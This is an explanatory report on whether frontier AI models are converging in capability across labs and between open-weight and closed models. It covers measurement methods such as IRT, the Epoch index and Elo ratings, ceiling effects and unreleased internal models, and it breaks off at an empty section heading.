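# Is the capability of frontier AI models converging across labs, and what follows for safety?

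## What convergence means and how a capability gap is measured

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. A few companies build them, mostly American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI) or Chinese (DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai). In training, a program adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until the model predicts text well. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant or an agent. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and other people use the model through the developer's service. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. Both kinds usually run inside a scaffold, software that gives the model tools, memory, instructions and repeated attempts. Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

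On many benchmarks, the best models of rival companies now have similar scores. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, describes the performance of top models as converging and competition as shifting towards cost and reliability. Some people argue that if every company's model can do roughly the same things, the danger depends less on who trains the strongest one and more on the scaffolds, how widely people deploy the models and what they connect them to. This raises the questions of whether the strongest models of different developers are really becoming equally capable and, if they are, whether the danger moves from the training of models to their use.

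Neither question has an answer until it is clear whose models are in the comparison, and on what scale.

### Three comparisons under one word

"Convergence" can mean that the leading closed labs are drawing level with one another, that the best open-weight models are catching up with the best closed ones, or that Chinese models are catching up with American ones. These claims matter for different reasons. If the leading labs are level, no single company can slow the field down by holding back its own model. If open-weight models are level with closed ones, safeguards on the closed models protect less, because a person who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. The Chinese–American comparison bears mostly on export controls and on what each government thinks it can safely agree to.

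The last two comparisons are distinct, even though Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as available only through the company's service, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4 31B as open-weight. Stanford HAI's report charts the two comparisons separately, and in its figures for March 2026 the highest-rated Chinese model is not the highest-rated open-weight model. Gaps can also move in opposite directions. The same report shows the leading labs getting closer to one another over a period in which open-weight models lost ground to closed ones.

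### Gap and lag

A capability gap is the difference in measured ability between two models on the same date. A lag is the time since the leader first reached the follower's current ability. The two measures are equivalent only while the leader improves at a constant rate, though people often treat them as interchangeable.

Suppose the frontier rises 15 points a year on some index of ability, and a rival is 8 points behind. The frontier passed the rival's present level 8/15 of a year ago, so the lag is 6.4 months. Now suppose the frontier's pace doubles to 30 points a year, and the rival still reaches every level 6.4 months after the leader. Over the next 6.4 months, the gap grows from 8 points to 16. Observers could therefore truthfully report either a steady gap, measured in months, or a widening one, measured in points.

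| Frontier's pace (points a year) | Gap (points) | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 12 |
| 15 | 8 | 6.4 |
| 30 | 16 | 6.4 |
| 30 | 8 | 3.2 |

The pace has in fact nearly doubled once already. Epoch AI found that the frontier rose by about 8 points a year on its index before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. A rival that trailed by a steady 8 points the whole way through would have seen its lag fall from a year to 6.4 months without gaining a single point on the leader. (The exact pace depends on where one starts the clock. Counting from September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, Epoch AI gets 14 points a year.)

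Whether to use the gap or the lag depends on the concern. The gap is the right measure for a contest at a given time, such as whether an attacker with the leading model can get past a defender with the second-best one. The lag matters more for estimating how long hospitals or software maintainers have to prepare before many more people have access to a new ability.

### Putting different tests on one scale

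Measuring a capability gap requires an index of capability. The percentage of tasks a model solves is a poor index, because developers and evaluators rarely run every model on every benchmark, so two models may have no test in common. A benchmark that was hard one year is also often useless the next, because every new model scores near the top.

Examiners met the same difficulty long ago with students who sit different papers, and their solution was item response theory (IRT), a statistical method that estimates ability and difficulty together. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation uses the simplest, one-parameter version. CAISI (2026), in its evaluation of the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, treats models as the students and individual benchmark tasks as the exam questions:

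p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that a given model solves a given task, θ (theta) is the model's ability, and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, so one can be subtracted from the other. The function σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. That chance rises to 73% if the model's ability is one unit higher and 88% if it is two units higher, and falls to 27% if it is one unit lower. Each extra unit multiplies the odds of success by e, about 2.7, anywhere on the scale.

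Analysts have to estimate θ and δ, which can't be observed directly, from a table of results with a row for each model and a column for each task. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce those results. Many cells can be blank, as long as some models have taken more than one test and so link the tests together. For example, suppose there are two tests, X and Y, and the tasks within each test are equally hard. Models A and B have taken X, and models B and C have taken Y. On X, A solves 50% and B solves 73%, which puts B one unit above A. On Y, B solves 50% and C solves 73%, which puts C one unit above B. C is therefore two units above A, although they never took the same test, and the formula gives predicted scores of about 27% for A on Y and about 88% for C on X.

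B links C and test Y to the rest of the scale. Without it, one could raise or lower C's ability and test Y's difficulty by the same amount without changing any prediction. Even with B, adding ten to every ability and every difficulty would change no prediction, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary and only differences between values are meaningful.

Most published figures on convergence use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is based on a close variant of this formula. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fits that variant to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs have no score. The paper excludes models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because they do little to link the tests to one another. The fit uses no data on release dates or computing power, so the steady rise in ability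 it shows is a finding rather than an assumption of the method.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates difficulty for a whole benchmark rather than for each task. Because a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks, it needs a slope as well as a difficulty. The expected score is σ(α[C − D]), where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. A steep slope means that the tasks are of similar difficulty, so a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them. Two benchmarks in the index, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles), have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 145.4 should score 50% on both. A model 8 points better should score about 65% on WeirdML and about 84% on ARC-AGI. The same capability gap therefore produces a score gap more than twice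 as large on ARC-AGI as on WeirdML, which is a good reason to distrust any claim about convergence that rests on a single benchmark.

The index now combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Its zero and unit are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. A model gets a score only if at least four of its results lie between 10% and 90%, and the published score is the middle of a range of plausible values. When Epoch AI launched the index, it observed that a 5-point gain went with roughly a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by the evaluator METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete. If that rate still holds, a model that leads another by 8 points can complete tasks about three times as long.

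One of the index's weaknesses bears directly on convergence: a single number cannot capture everything a model can do. Ho and colleagues compared the scores their formula predicted with the actual scores. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests understanding of images. Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence of specialisation. Still, two models with equal index scores may differ greatly in the specific capability a safety analyst cares about, such as finding flaws in software.

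The scores also change over time, because Epoch AI fits all models jointly and new results for some can shift the others. In the data behind Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models, which runs to late May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scores 159.4 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6, a gap of under 8 points. A later table from Epoch AI has them at 161.7 and 151.0, nearly 11 points apart. The extra 3 points came from refitting the scores of the same two models, and they equal more than two months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. Changes of this size have little effect on trends over several years, but they could erase a reported 2-point narrowing since spring.

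A benchmark score also depends on the scaffold, which is the software around the model, and on how much computation the model may use. CAISI holds both constant across the models it tests. Many of the scores that Ho and colleagues gathered from outside sources come from different set-ups, so some of the apparent difference between two models may be due to their scaffolds.

### False convergence near the ceiling

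The logistic curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, so models near either end can seem to have converged when they have not.

Two models one unit of ability apart score 50% and 73% on a hard test whose difficulty equals the weaker model's ability. On an easy test, with difficulty four units below the weaker model's ability, they score 98.2% and 99.3%. The gap in scores shrinks from 23 percentage points to about one, though the models' abilities have not changed. The stronger model's odds of success are still 2.7 times the weaker model's, but detecting this on the easy test would take thousands of questions and an answer key without mistakes. So if a field keeps using a benchmark while its models improve, their scores will converge near the top even if their abilities do not.

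CAISI's results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro show the pattern well:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics contest) | 96% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics contest) | 99% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (moving software between languages) | 78% | 44% |
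| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 32% |

The two models score about the same in the top half of this table, but in the bottom half one solves roughly twice as many tasks as the other. The halves differ in subject as well as difficulty, and two of the three benchmarks with wide gaps are not public, so developers had less chance to train for them. DeepSeek V4 Pro may be as good as GPT-5.5 at mathematics, but contest scores of 96% are not enough to tell, because two models of quite different strength could both get them.

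A benchmark can also hide a gap between two models when it is so hard that both score near zero. In data that Epoch AI published to help readers interpret the index, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and OpenAI's o1-mini are 8 points apart on the index. They scored 0% and 1% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but 8% and 47% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of contest problems of middling difficulty.

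IRT corrects for much of this, because the formula accounts for scores bunching at the ends of the scale and gives them little weight. But it can't supply information the tests didn't collect, so when the best models are near the ceiling on most benchmarks in an index, their ranking depends on the few hard ones that remain, whose difficulty is the least certain. Ho and colleagues think their own fit overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because hardly any model had done well on them yet.

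### Elo ratings, and why percentages of them mislead

The other common measure is a rating system that comes from chess. On the website Arena, which *Chatbot Arena* (2024) introduced, a user types a request, two models answer anonymously, and the user votes for the better answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) puts the number of votes at over 3 million. The site turns these votes into ratings with a statistical model called Bradley–Terry. *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) gives the probability that model B beats model A as 1/(1 + e^(ζA − ζB)), where ζA and ζB are the strengths of the two models. This is the same logistic curve as in IRT, with a rival model in place of the task.

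Elo-type ratings stretch that scale so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. One unit of θ or ζ equals about 174 Elo points. A model with a lead of 100 points is expected to win 64% of the votes, rising to 76% at 200 points and 91% at 400.

As with IRT, the zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary, so a difference between ratings can't meaningfully be expressed as a percentage. Stanford HAI does this when it reports that the top American model, at 1,503, led the top Chinese one, at 1,464, by 2.7%. The same 39 points would have been a lead of 1.6% if Arena had started its scale 1,000 points higher, and 8.4% if it had started 1,000 points lower. A 39-point lead means that users can be expected to prefer the American model in about 56% of votes, which is a small advantage.

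It also matters what the points measure. CAISI reports its IRT results on an Elo-type scale too, on which 200 points roughly triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points there and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. Those 460 points multiply the odds about fourteenfold, so on a task that the DeepSeek model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. So the American lead over China was 39 points on Arena in March 2026 and 460 on CAISI's scale a few weeks later. The models were not the same ones, but most of the difference probably lies in the opponents. CAISI's models compete against hard tasks. Arena's compete against each other on whatever users happen to type, and when both models answer a request correctly the vote has to turn on style or tone. That is a ceiling effect as well, only harder to spot, because no score anywhere near 100% gives it away. (Epoch AI leaves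 Elo-style leaderboards out of its index for a more mundane reason: the formula needs scores between 0 and 1.)

### Looking back and looking forward

The lag between open-weight and closed models can be defined in two ways. The backward-looking lag is the age of the closed model that today's best open-weight model matches. The forward-looking lag is the time that will pass before some open-weight model matches today's best closed model. The forward-looking lag is more useful for most safety purposes because it is the time left to prepare, but nobody can measure it yet.

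GPT-5 is a convenient example because its score is 150 by definition. OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025, and the first open-weight model above 150 in Epoch AI's data is Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026. The interval of a little over eight months is both how far open-weight models lagged behind GPT-5 and how long GPT-5's lead over them lasted. Someone could calculate it from the release dates in April 2026, but could only guess it in August 2025. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which began a new interval.

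Suppose the follower is g points behind, the leader has been advancing at p points a year, and the follower will advance at q points a year. The backward-looking lag is then g/p years, and the forward-looking lag is g/q years. If the gap is 8 points and the leader's pace has been 15 points a year, the backward-looking lag is 6.4 months. The forward-looking lag is also 6.4 months if the follower advances at 15 points a year, but it is 9.6 months at 10 points a year and 4.8 months at 20. Only the forward-looking lag depends on a forecast, because the leader's pace is already on record.

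Averaging the forward-looking lags of only those closed models that open-weight models have already matched does not solve this problem, because it understates the lag for recent models. Among closed models released in the past six months, the average includes only those that were matched quickly and excludes those that have not yet been matched, which have the longer lags.

A good part of the disagreement over how far behind open-weight models are comes from choices about how to measure the lag, even in retrospect. On its release day, Kimi K2.6 scored a little above GPT-5, then eight months old, and a little below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, then five months old. Its lag was eight months if counted from the release of GPT-5, the model it had matched, or five months if counted from the release of Gemini 3 Pro, when the frontier moved past its level. Epoch AI counts the second way, and does so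 for every day of the period, because a follower's lag grows by one day each day between releases. Because scores are uncertain, Epoch treats an open-weight model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of repeated fits to resampled data, which is generous to the follower. Under this rule, the average lag for the first five months of 2026 was four months, while the average gap was 8 points. Requiring the open-weight model's best estimate to be strictly higher raises the lag to six months, which is close to the result of dividing the gap by the frontier's pace. CAISI, which uses other benchmarks and a trend line through the leading models, estimates a lag of about eight months.

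All these measures count from the day a company releases a model. Epoch AI points out that leading closed labs sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons. If a lab ran a model internally for four months before releasing it, a rival that matches it six months after release is ten months behind.

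## How far apart the leading closed labs are

In mid-August 2026, the best released models of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta were within 7.3 points of one another on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 22 points at the end of 2025. Most of that narrowing came from Meta, which had been very far behind and then released a much better model. OpenAI and Anthropic are now about level, but the gap between first and third place was the same in August as at the end of 2025.

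### Gaps and lags on the Epoch index

The table compares each lab's highest-scoring released model at four dates, based on the data Epoch AI used in September 2026. Each cell gives the gap to the leader in points, then the lag in months. The lag starts on the day any lab first released a model that scored at least as high as the follower's.

| Lab | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 13 August 2026 |
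|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | leader | leader | leader | 0.8 points, 2.1 months |
| Anthropic | 5.1 points, 9.6 months | 8.4 points, 3.6 months | 5.1 points, 4.8 months | leader |
| Google | 9.3 points, 9.6 months | 7.5 points, 3.6 months | 2.0 points, 0.7 months | 5.4 points, 5.3 months |
| xAI | no score | 11.9 points, 3.6 months | 8.2 points, 8.5 months | 6.3 points, 6.2 months |
| Meta | 12.6 points, 9.6 months | 13.7 points, 6.4 months | 22.0 points, 15.6 months | 7.3 points, 6.2 months |

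Several labs share the same lag because one release can overtake all of them at once, as GPT-4 did in March 2023 and OpenAI's first reasoning models did in September 2024. Tiny differences in score can also change a lag by months. Meta's best model in August scored a tenth of a point above GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025. If it had scored slightly below that model, Meta's lag would have been eight months instead of six.

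A single release can sharply reduce a lab's measured lag. Llama 4 Maverick was Meta's best model on the index for a year, and by 7 April 2026 Meta was nearly 19 months behind. The next day it released Muse Spark, which scored almost 20 points higher, and the lag fell to under five months. Meta had been training a better model all along, so its earlier lag reflected when it released models as well as its ability.

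Google's position in August has a similar explanation. Its best score came from Gemini 3.7 Flash, part of its line of smaller models, and the day before that release its lag was eight months. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) pointed out that the fast pace of Flash releases had not extended to the flagship Pro line, whose latest model on the index dated from February. The August column therefore compares a small Google model with its rivals' flagships. Google did see a real weakness in agents, though. Fortune describes a memo in which its cofounder Sergey Brin urged staff to close the gap.

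Over the 41 months from the release of GPT-4 to mid-August 2026, OpenAI spent about 7.5 months behind the frontier, Anthropic 35 and Google 40. xAI and Meta never led. The usual statistic makes the contest look much more even because it counts every change of leading model, including those within one company. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports 17 such changes on the index since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. The September data also contain 17 changes, and in eight of them OpenAI replaced a model of its own. From April to November 2025, only OpenAI led, with four successive models.

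The top two labs are too close to rank. In the data behind Epoch AI's July analysis of how long each model led, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0. By September, refitting had changed the scores to 161.7 and 162.5, and by those scores Anthropic had led since June. Epoch AI's 90% ranges for the two models overlap almost completely. The ranges for Claude Fable 5 and Google's best August model barely overlap, so Google's gap is less likely to be noise.

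### Dated snapshots from a second index

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes another composite, the Intelligence Index. The company runs the tests itself, under the same conditions for every model, and takes a weighted average of the scores. The index has no IRT model to link old tests to new ones, so every score falls when the company swaps in harder benchmarks. Claude Fable 5 scored 64.9 in early June 2026, 60 in late July and 50 in September, each time on a different version of the index. Scores can only be meaningfully compared within one version.

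Version 4.0 lasted long enough to show some movement:

| Version 4.0 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | First to third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 49 | 50 | 48 | 2 points |
| February 2026 | 53 | 51 | 57 | 6 points |
| Late April 2026 | 57 | 60 | 57 | 3 points |
| 9 June 2026 | 65 | 60 | 57 | 8 points |

The launch scores come from The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*, which called them a three-way tie, and the February scores come from *Gemini Takes the Lead*. The April figures are for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They match the 7 June copy of the leaderboard in MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), which also lists xAI's Grok 4.3 at 53. On 9 June, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Claude Fable 5 nearly 5 points ahead of any other lab's best model. The three labs did not converge over these months, as the distance between them grew and shrank with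 each release. Google scored 57 in both February and June, while the other two passed it.

The ranking was just as unstable in the autumn. In early September Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second, followed by Meta, xAI (under the name SpaceXAI), two Chinese labs and, in seventh place, Google. Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, and Artificial Analysis' *Articles* (2026) described Google as "back as one of the top three labs". Four weeks later Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first, which took Google from seventh to first in under eight weeks. By late November Google was third again, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

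Meta's position is the hardest to judge. In September, Artificial Analysis scored Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra at 53 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 48 on version 4.3 of its index. In November, it scored Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and Meta's Muse Wonder at 44. Both November scores came after the switch to version 5, which Raschka (2026) had adopted throughout a gallery of models by 2 November, so the 21-point gap is a fair comparison of those two models. The scores don't show that Meta fell 16 points further behind in two months, because the September version was easier and used different tests.

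Meta also has a stronger version of Muse Wonder, called Muse Wonder Full. Artificial Analysis rates it at 1857 on GDPval-AA, a test of office work, and Claude Opus 5.5 at 1866. Each rating has a margin of error of about 25 points, so the two models are effectively level. GDPval-AA made up a fifth of the Intelligence Index in June (Artificial Analysis, 2026), but version 5 of the index leaves it out. Meta's strongest model is therefore probably less than 21 points behind the leading model, though one good result can't establish how far behind it is.

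### What a 2.7% lead in votes amounts to

Stanford HAI reported an American lead over China of 2.7%, which was 39 points on Arena. With that lead, the American model would win about 56 of every 100 votes. Roughly 300 votes would be enough to show that the preference is not due to chance. Arena collects far more than that, so its votes can show quite reliably which of two models users prefer, even when the preference is slight.

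A vote records which answer a person preferred when they read it, on a request they chose. Votes are useful for predicting which assistant people will enjoy using, but much less useful for tasks the voter could not have done. Voters won't mark down a proof for a mistake they can't find, or learn that code fails if they never run it. Votes and tests can also rank models differently. When Gemini 3.1 Pro led the Intelligence Index by 4 points in February, *Gemini Takes the Lead* noted that it trailed on some user-preference rankings.

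Test scores show a larger American lead. Epoch AI found that since 2023 Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average, and never by less than four. That is longer than the few weeks a reader would probably guess from the 2.7% figure alone.

### Equal totals, different strengths

Two models with the same total score can be good at different things. In the September tie at 53 points, Artificial Analysis found Claude Fable 5.1 ahead on SciCode, a scientific programming test, and on AA-Briefcase, which simulates long business projects. GPT-6 Astra led by 59% to 52% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where an agent works through a computer's command line. It also completed 42% of the business workflows in AutomationBench-AA without breaking any rule, compared with 32% for Claude. These differences have little effect on a weighted average. Terminal-Bench had a weight of 10%, so a 7-point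 lead there adds only 0.7 points to the total. The models also differed in cost, with a task on the index averaging $3.26 for GPT-6 Astra and $7.63 for Claude Fable 5.1.

On some specialised tests one lab has a clear lead. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* includes a benchmark of tax work, in which agents search a client's records for issues the client has missed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passes 10.8% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra 4.8%. Two other Claude models also score above 9%, while no rival lab's model scores above 6%, so the lead does not look like one model's luck. The gap is only 6 percentage points because the test is so hard, but Claude Sonnet 5.5's odds of passing are 2.4 times those of GPT-6 Astra.

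In June, Claude Fable 5 had a lead of the same size in mathematics. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives scores of 88% and about 75%, again a ratio of 2.4 in the odds. That lead was gone by September. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on the same tier, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Leads on particular tests seem about as temporary as leads on the totals, although the tax benchmark is too recent to tell whether Anthropic's lead there will also disappear.

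Because a general score is only a rough guide to any one skill, Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, all on the same scale as its general index. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as a typical 160-point model, but worse on other tests. The cybersecurity index uses many tests that are not in the general index, so two labs could score the same on the general index and still be far apart on cybersecurity.

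### The models that labs have not released

Everything so far concerns models the public can use, except for a few that a lab opened to selected users. The labs also have an internal frontier of models that they have built and are testing or using but have not released. Evidence about these models is patchy, but there is enough to show that they matter.

The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the model could find software vulnerabilities on its own. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that partner organisations in the company's Project Glasswing were already using it to find and fix bugs. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Epoch AI reads this as a sign that AI is finding flaws at scale. If so, a model that most people could not use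 had already increased the number of vulnerabilities disclosed.

Mythos Preview also shows how public scores can mislead about the order of labs. In late April, Anthropic's best public model was Claude Opus 4.7, almost 6 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro on Epoch AI's index. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, Digital Applied (2026) lists Opus 4.7 at 87.6%, Mythos Preview at 93.9% and Claude Fable 5, which came out in June and drew level with GPT-5.5 Pro, at 95.0%. One benchmark near its ceiling is thin evidence. But if Mythos Preview was close to Fable 5 in general, Anthropic may have had a model about as good as GPT-5.5 Pro at a time when the index had it more than two months behind. (OpenAI may have had something better in reserve as well.)

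Even a released model's score can understate the capability its developer has. Artificial Analysis says Claude Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, with extra safeguards that can pass flagged requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in about 8% of Intelligence Index tasks. The published score of 64.9 therefore reflects both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, and Mythos 5, without those safeguards, might have scored higher.

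In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. They contained solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The three withdrawn preprints had a sign error. In *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz adds that the model had worked on about 4,000 research problems, mostly from a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on around 9% of them. These results don't measure OpenAI's lead over other labs, because no rival has published results for the same list.

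In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely. Both labs therefore probably have much stronger models than they have released, but the report doesn't show which of the two is ahead or where the other three labs stand. Google has at least one unreleased system, an "AI co-mathematician" that appears in Epoch AI's data without a score. If Google, xAI and Meta have nothing comparable to Anthropic's and OpenAI's unreleased models, the five labs are further apart than their public models suggest.

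Differences in release delays can hide gaps between labs. Suppose labs A and B have equal public scores, and both improve by 14 points a year, the recent pace of the frontier. Lab A releases each model two months after finishing it, and lab B waits eight months. Lab B's best internal model is then 7 points better than lab A's, a gap as wide as the one between first and last among all five labs in August. If lab B starts to wait longer, lab A will overtake it in public scores, even though neither lab's rate of progress has changed. Competition could also hide a gap, since a lab that is well ahead may see no reason to release a model better than it needs to match its rivals.

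Settling how far apart the leading closed labs are would require running the same tests on every lab's best internal model on the same date, which nobody outside the labs can do. Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5 before its release, but it had Anthropic's cooperation and the model was about to come out. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used its own version of the Epoch index, which combines internal tests with public ones, according to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Anthropic can use that version to track how fast its own models are improving, but other labs have no scores on it.

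## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight model about two to ten months behind the best released closed model. Indexes that combine many tests, most of them public, usually show a lag of two to six months, while private tests usually show a longer one. Analysts disagree about whether the lag has halved, held steady or grown.

### The estimates over time

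In a 2024 report, Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the kind of task. Those figures are now out of date, and Epoch AI has since used its Capabilities Index to calculate a single average. In October 2025, it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of about three months, or 7 points on the index, since January 2023. For the first five months of 2026, the average gap was four months, or 8 points, with a 90% range of 7 to 11 points.

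The lag may have grown slightly, but the difference between 7 and 8 points is too small to rely on, partly because the scale changed. Epoch AI likened the 7-point gap to the one between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but those two models are less than 3 points apart in its May 2026 data. The gap also rose and fell as new models came out. It was about 6 points just after Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January, 9.5 points after OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro in March, and 6 points again for three days in April, between the releases of Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5.

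The four-month figure also depends on Epoch AI's rule that a statistical tie counts as catching up. Under strict comparisons, the lag is six months. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 shows why Epoch AI wanted some allowance for noise. In April 2026 it scored six hundredths of a point below GPT-5, a model eight months older. That difference is too small to mean anything, yet under a strict comparison GLM-5.1 had still not caught up. However, counting ties makes the measured lag shorter when scores are noisier, because an open-weight model can then more easily tie with closed models that are really better.

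The boldest claim about the trend is that the time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones has halved with each era in the history of language models. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide this history into three eras and time how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each. They chose benchmarks typical of each era, scaled the scores so that the best result was 100, and averaged them.

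| Era | Closed model | Open-weight model that matched it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | about 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek R1-0528, May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months |
| Agents | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |

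Three eras is a small sample, and the catch-up time halved in the last step only if it is measured from Claude Opus 4.5. Cloutier and colleagues chose that model because users found it reliable, although GPT-5.2 did better on the researchers' own tests. Measured from GPT-5.2, the catch-up time fell by less than a third.

The 8.5-month figure for the reasoning era is also open to question. DeepSeek released the original R1 in January 2025, 4.3 months after o1-preview. In SemiAnalysis's composite, R1 was still 12 points short of the closed frontier, and only the revised version in May closed the gap. Other analysts, using different tests, say the original R1 matched o1-preview. By their count, the catch-up time was 4.3 months in the reasoning era and 4.8 or 6 months in the next, so it did not shrink.

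The leading labs also released models more often. SemiAnalysis reports that they averaged one every 213 days in the first era, every 120 days in the second and every 51 days in the third. Dividing the catch-up times by those intervals shows that open-weight models took about 2.4 frontier releases to catch up in the first era, 2.2 in the second and 2.9 or 3.7 in the third. Open-weight models caught up sooner with each era, but by then the leading labs had released about as many new models as before, or more.

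The most recent estimate comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 3 December 2026). It uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, it counts the days since a released closed model first scored as high. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, while the overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

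Raschka's figures for flagship models on the day their weights came out show no steady decline:

| Open-weight model | Lag when the weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

Kimi K3.1 Pro had a shorter lag than R1, but so did Llama 3.1 405B, more than two years earlier. Raschka dates open-weight models from when people can download them, which is the right date for anyone worried about users removing safeguards. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had sold access to the model through its own service since 23 October. Counting from that day, the lag was only 52 days.

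In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, written around June 2026, Dborin (2026) plotted how far open-weight models trailed closed ones on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. He extended the lag's decline since mid-2024 in a straight line, which reached zero on 3 December. Dborin, who founded the AI vendor Doubleword, was half joking. When he repeated the exercise for 18 separate measures from Artificial Analysis, the average lag stayed flat at just under five months. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but on most of the other tests it had grown moderately.

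Raschka's figure of 93 days for the day of the forecast is closer to the flat average than to zero, but he used a different index from the one Dborin extrapolated. Scores on the Intelligence Index also suggest that the gap did not close. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on it, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, and extrapolating the gap to zero looked reasonable. By early December, newer closed models had come out and Artificial Analysis had moved to a harder version of the index. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models.

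### Kimi K3 and the choice of index

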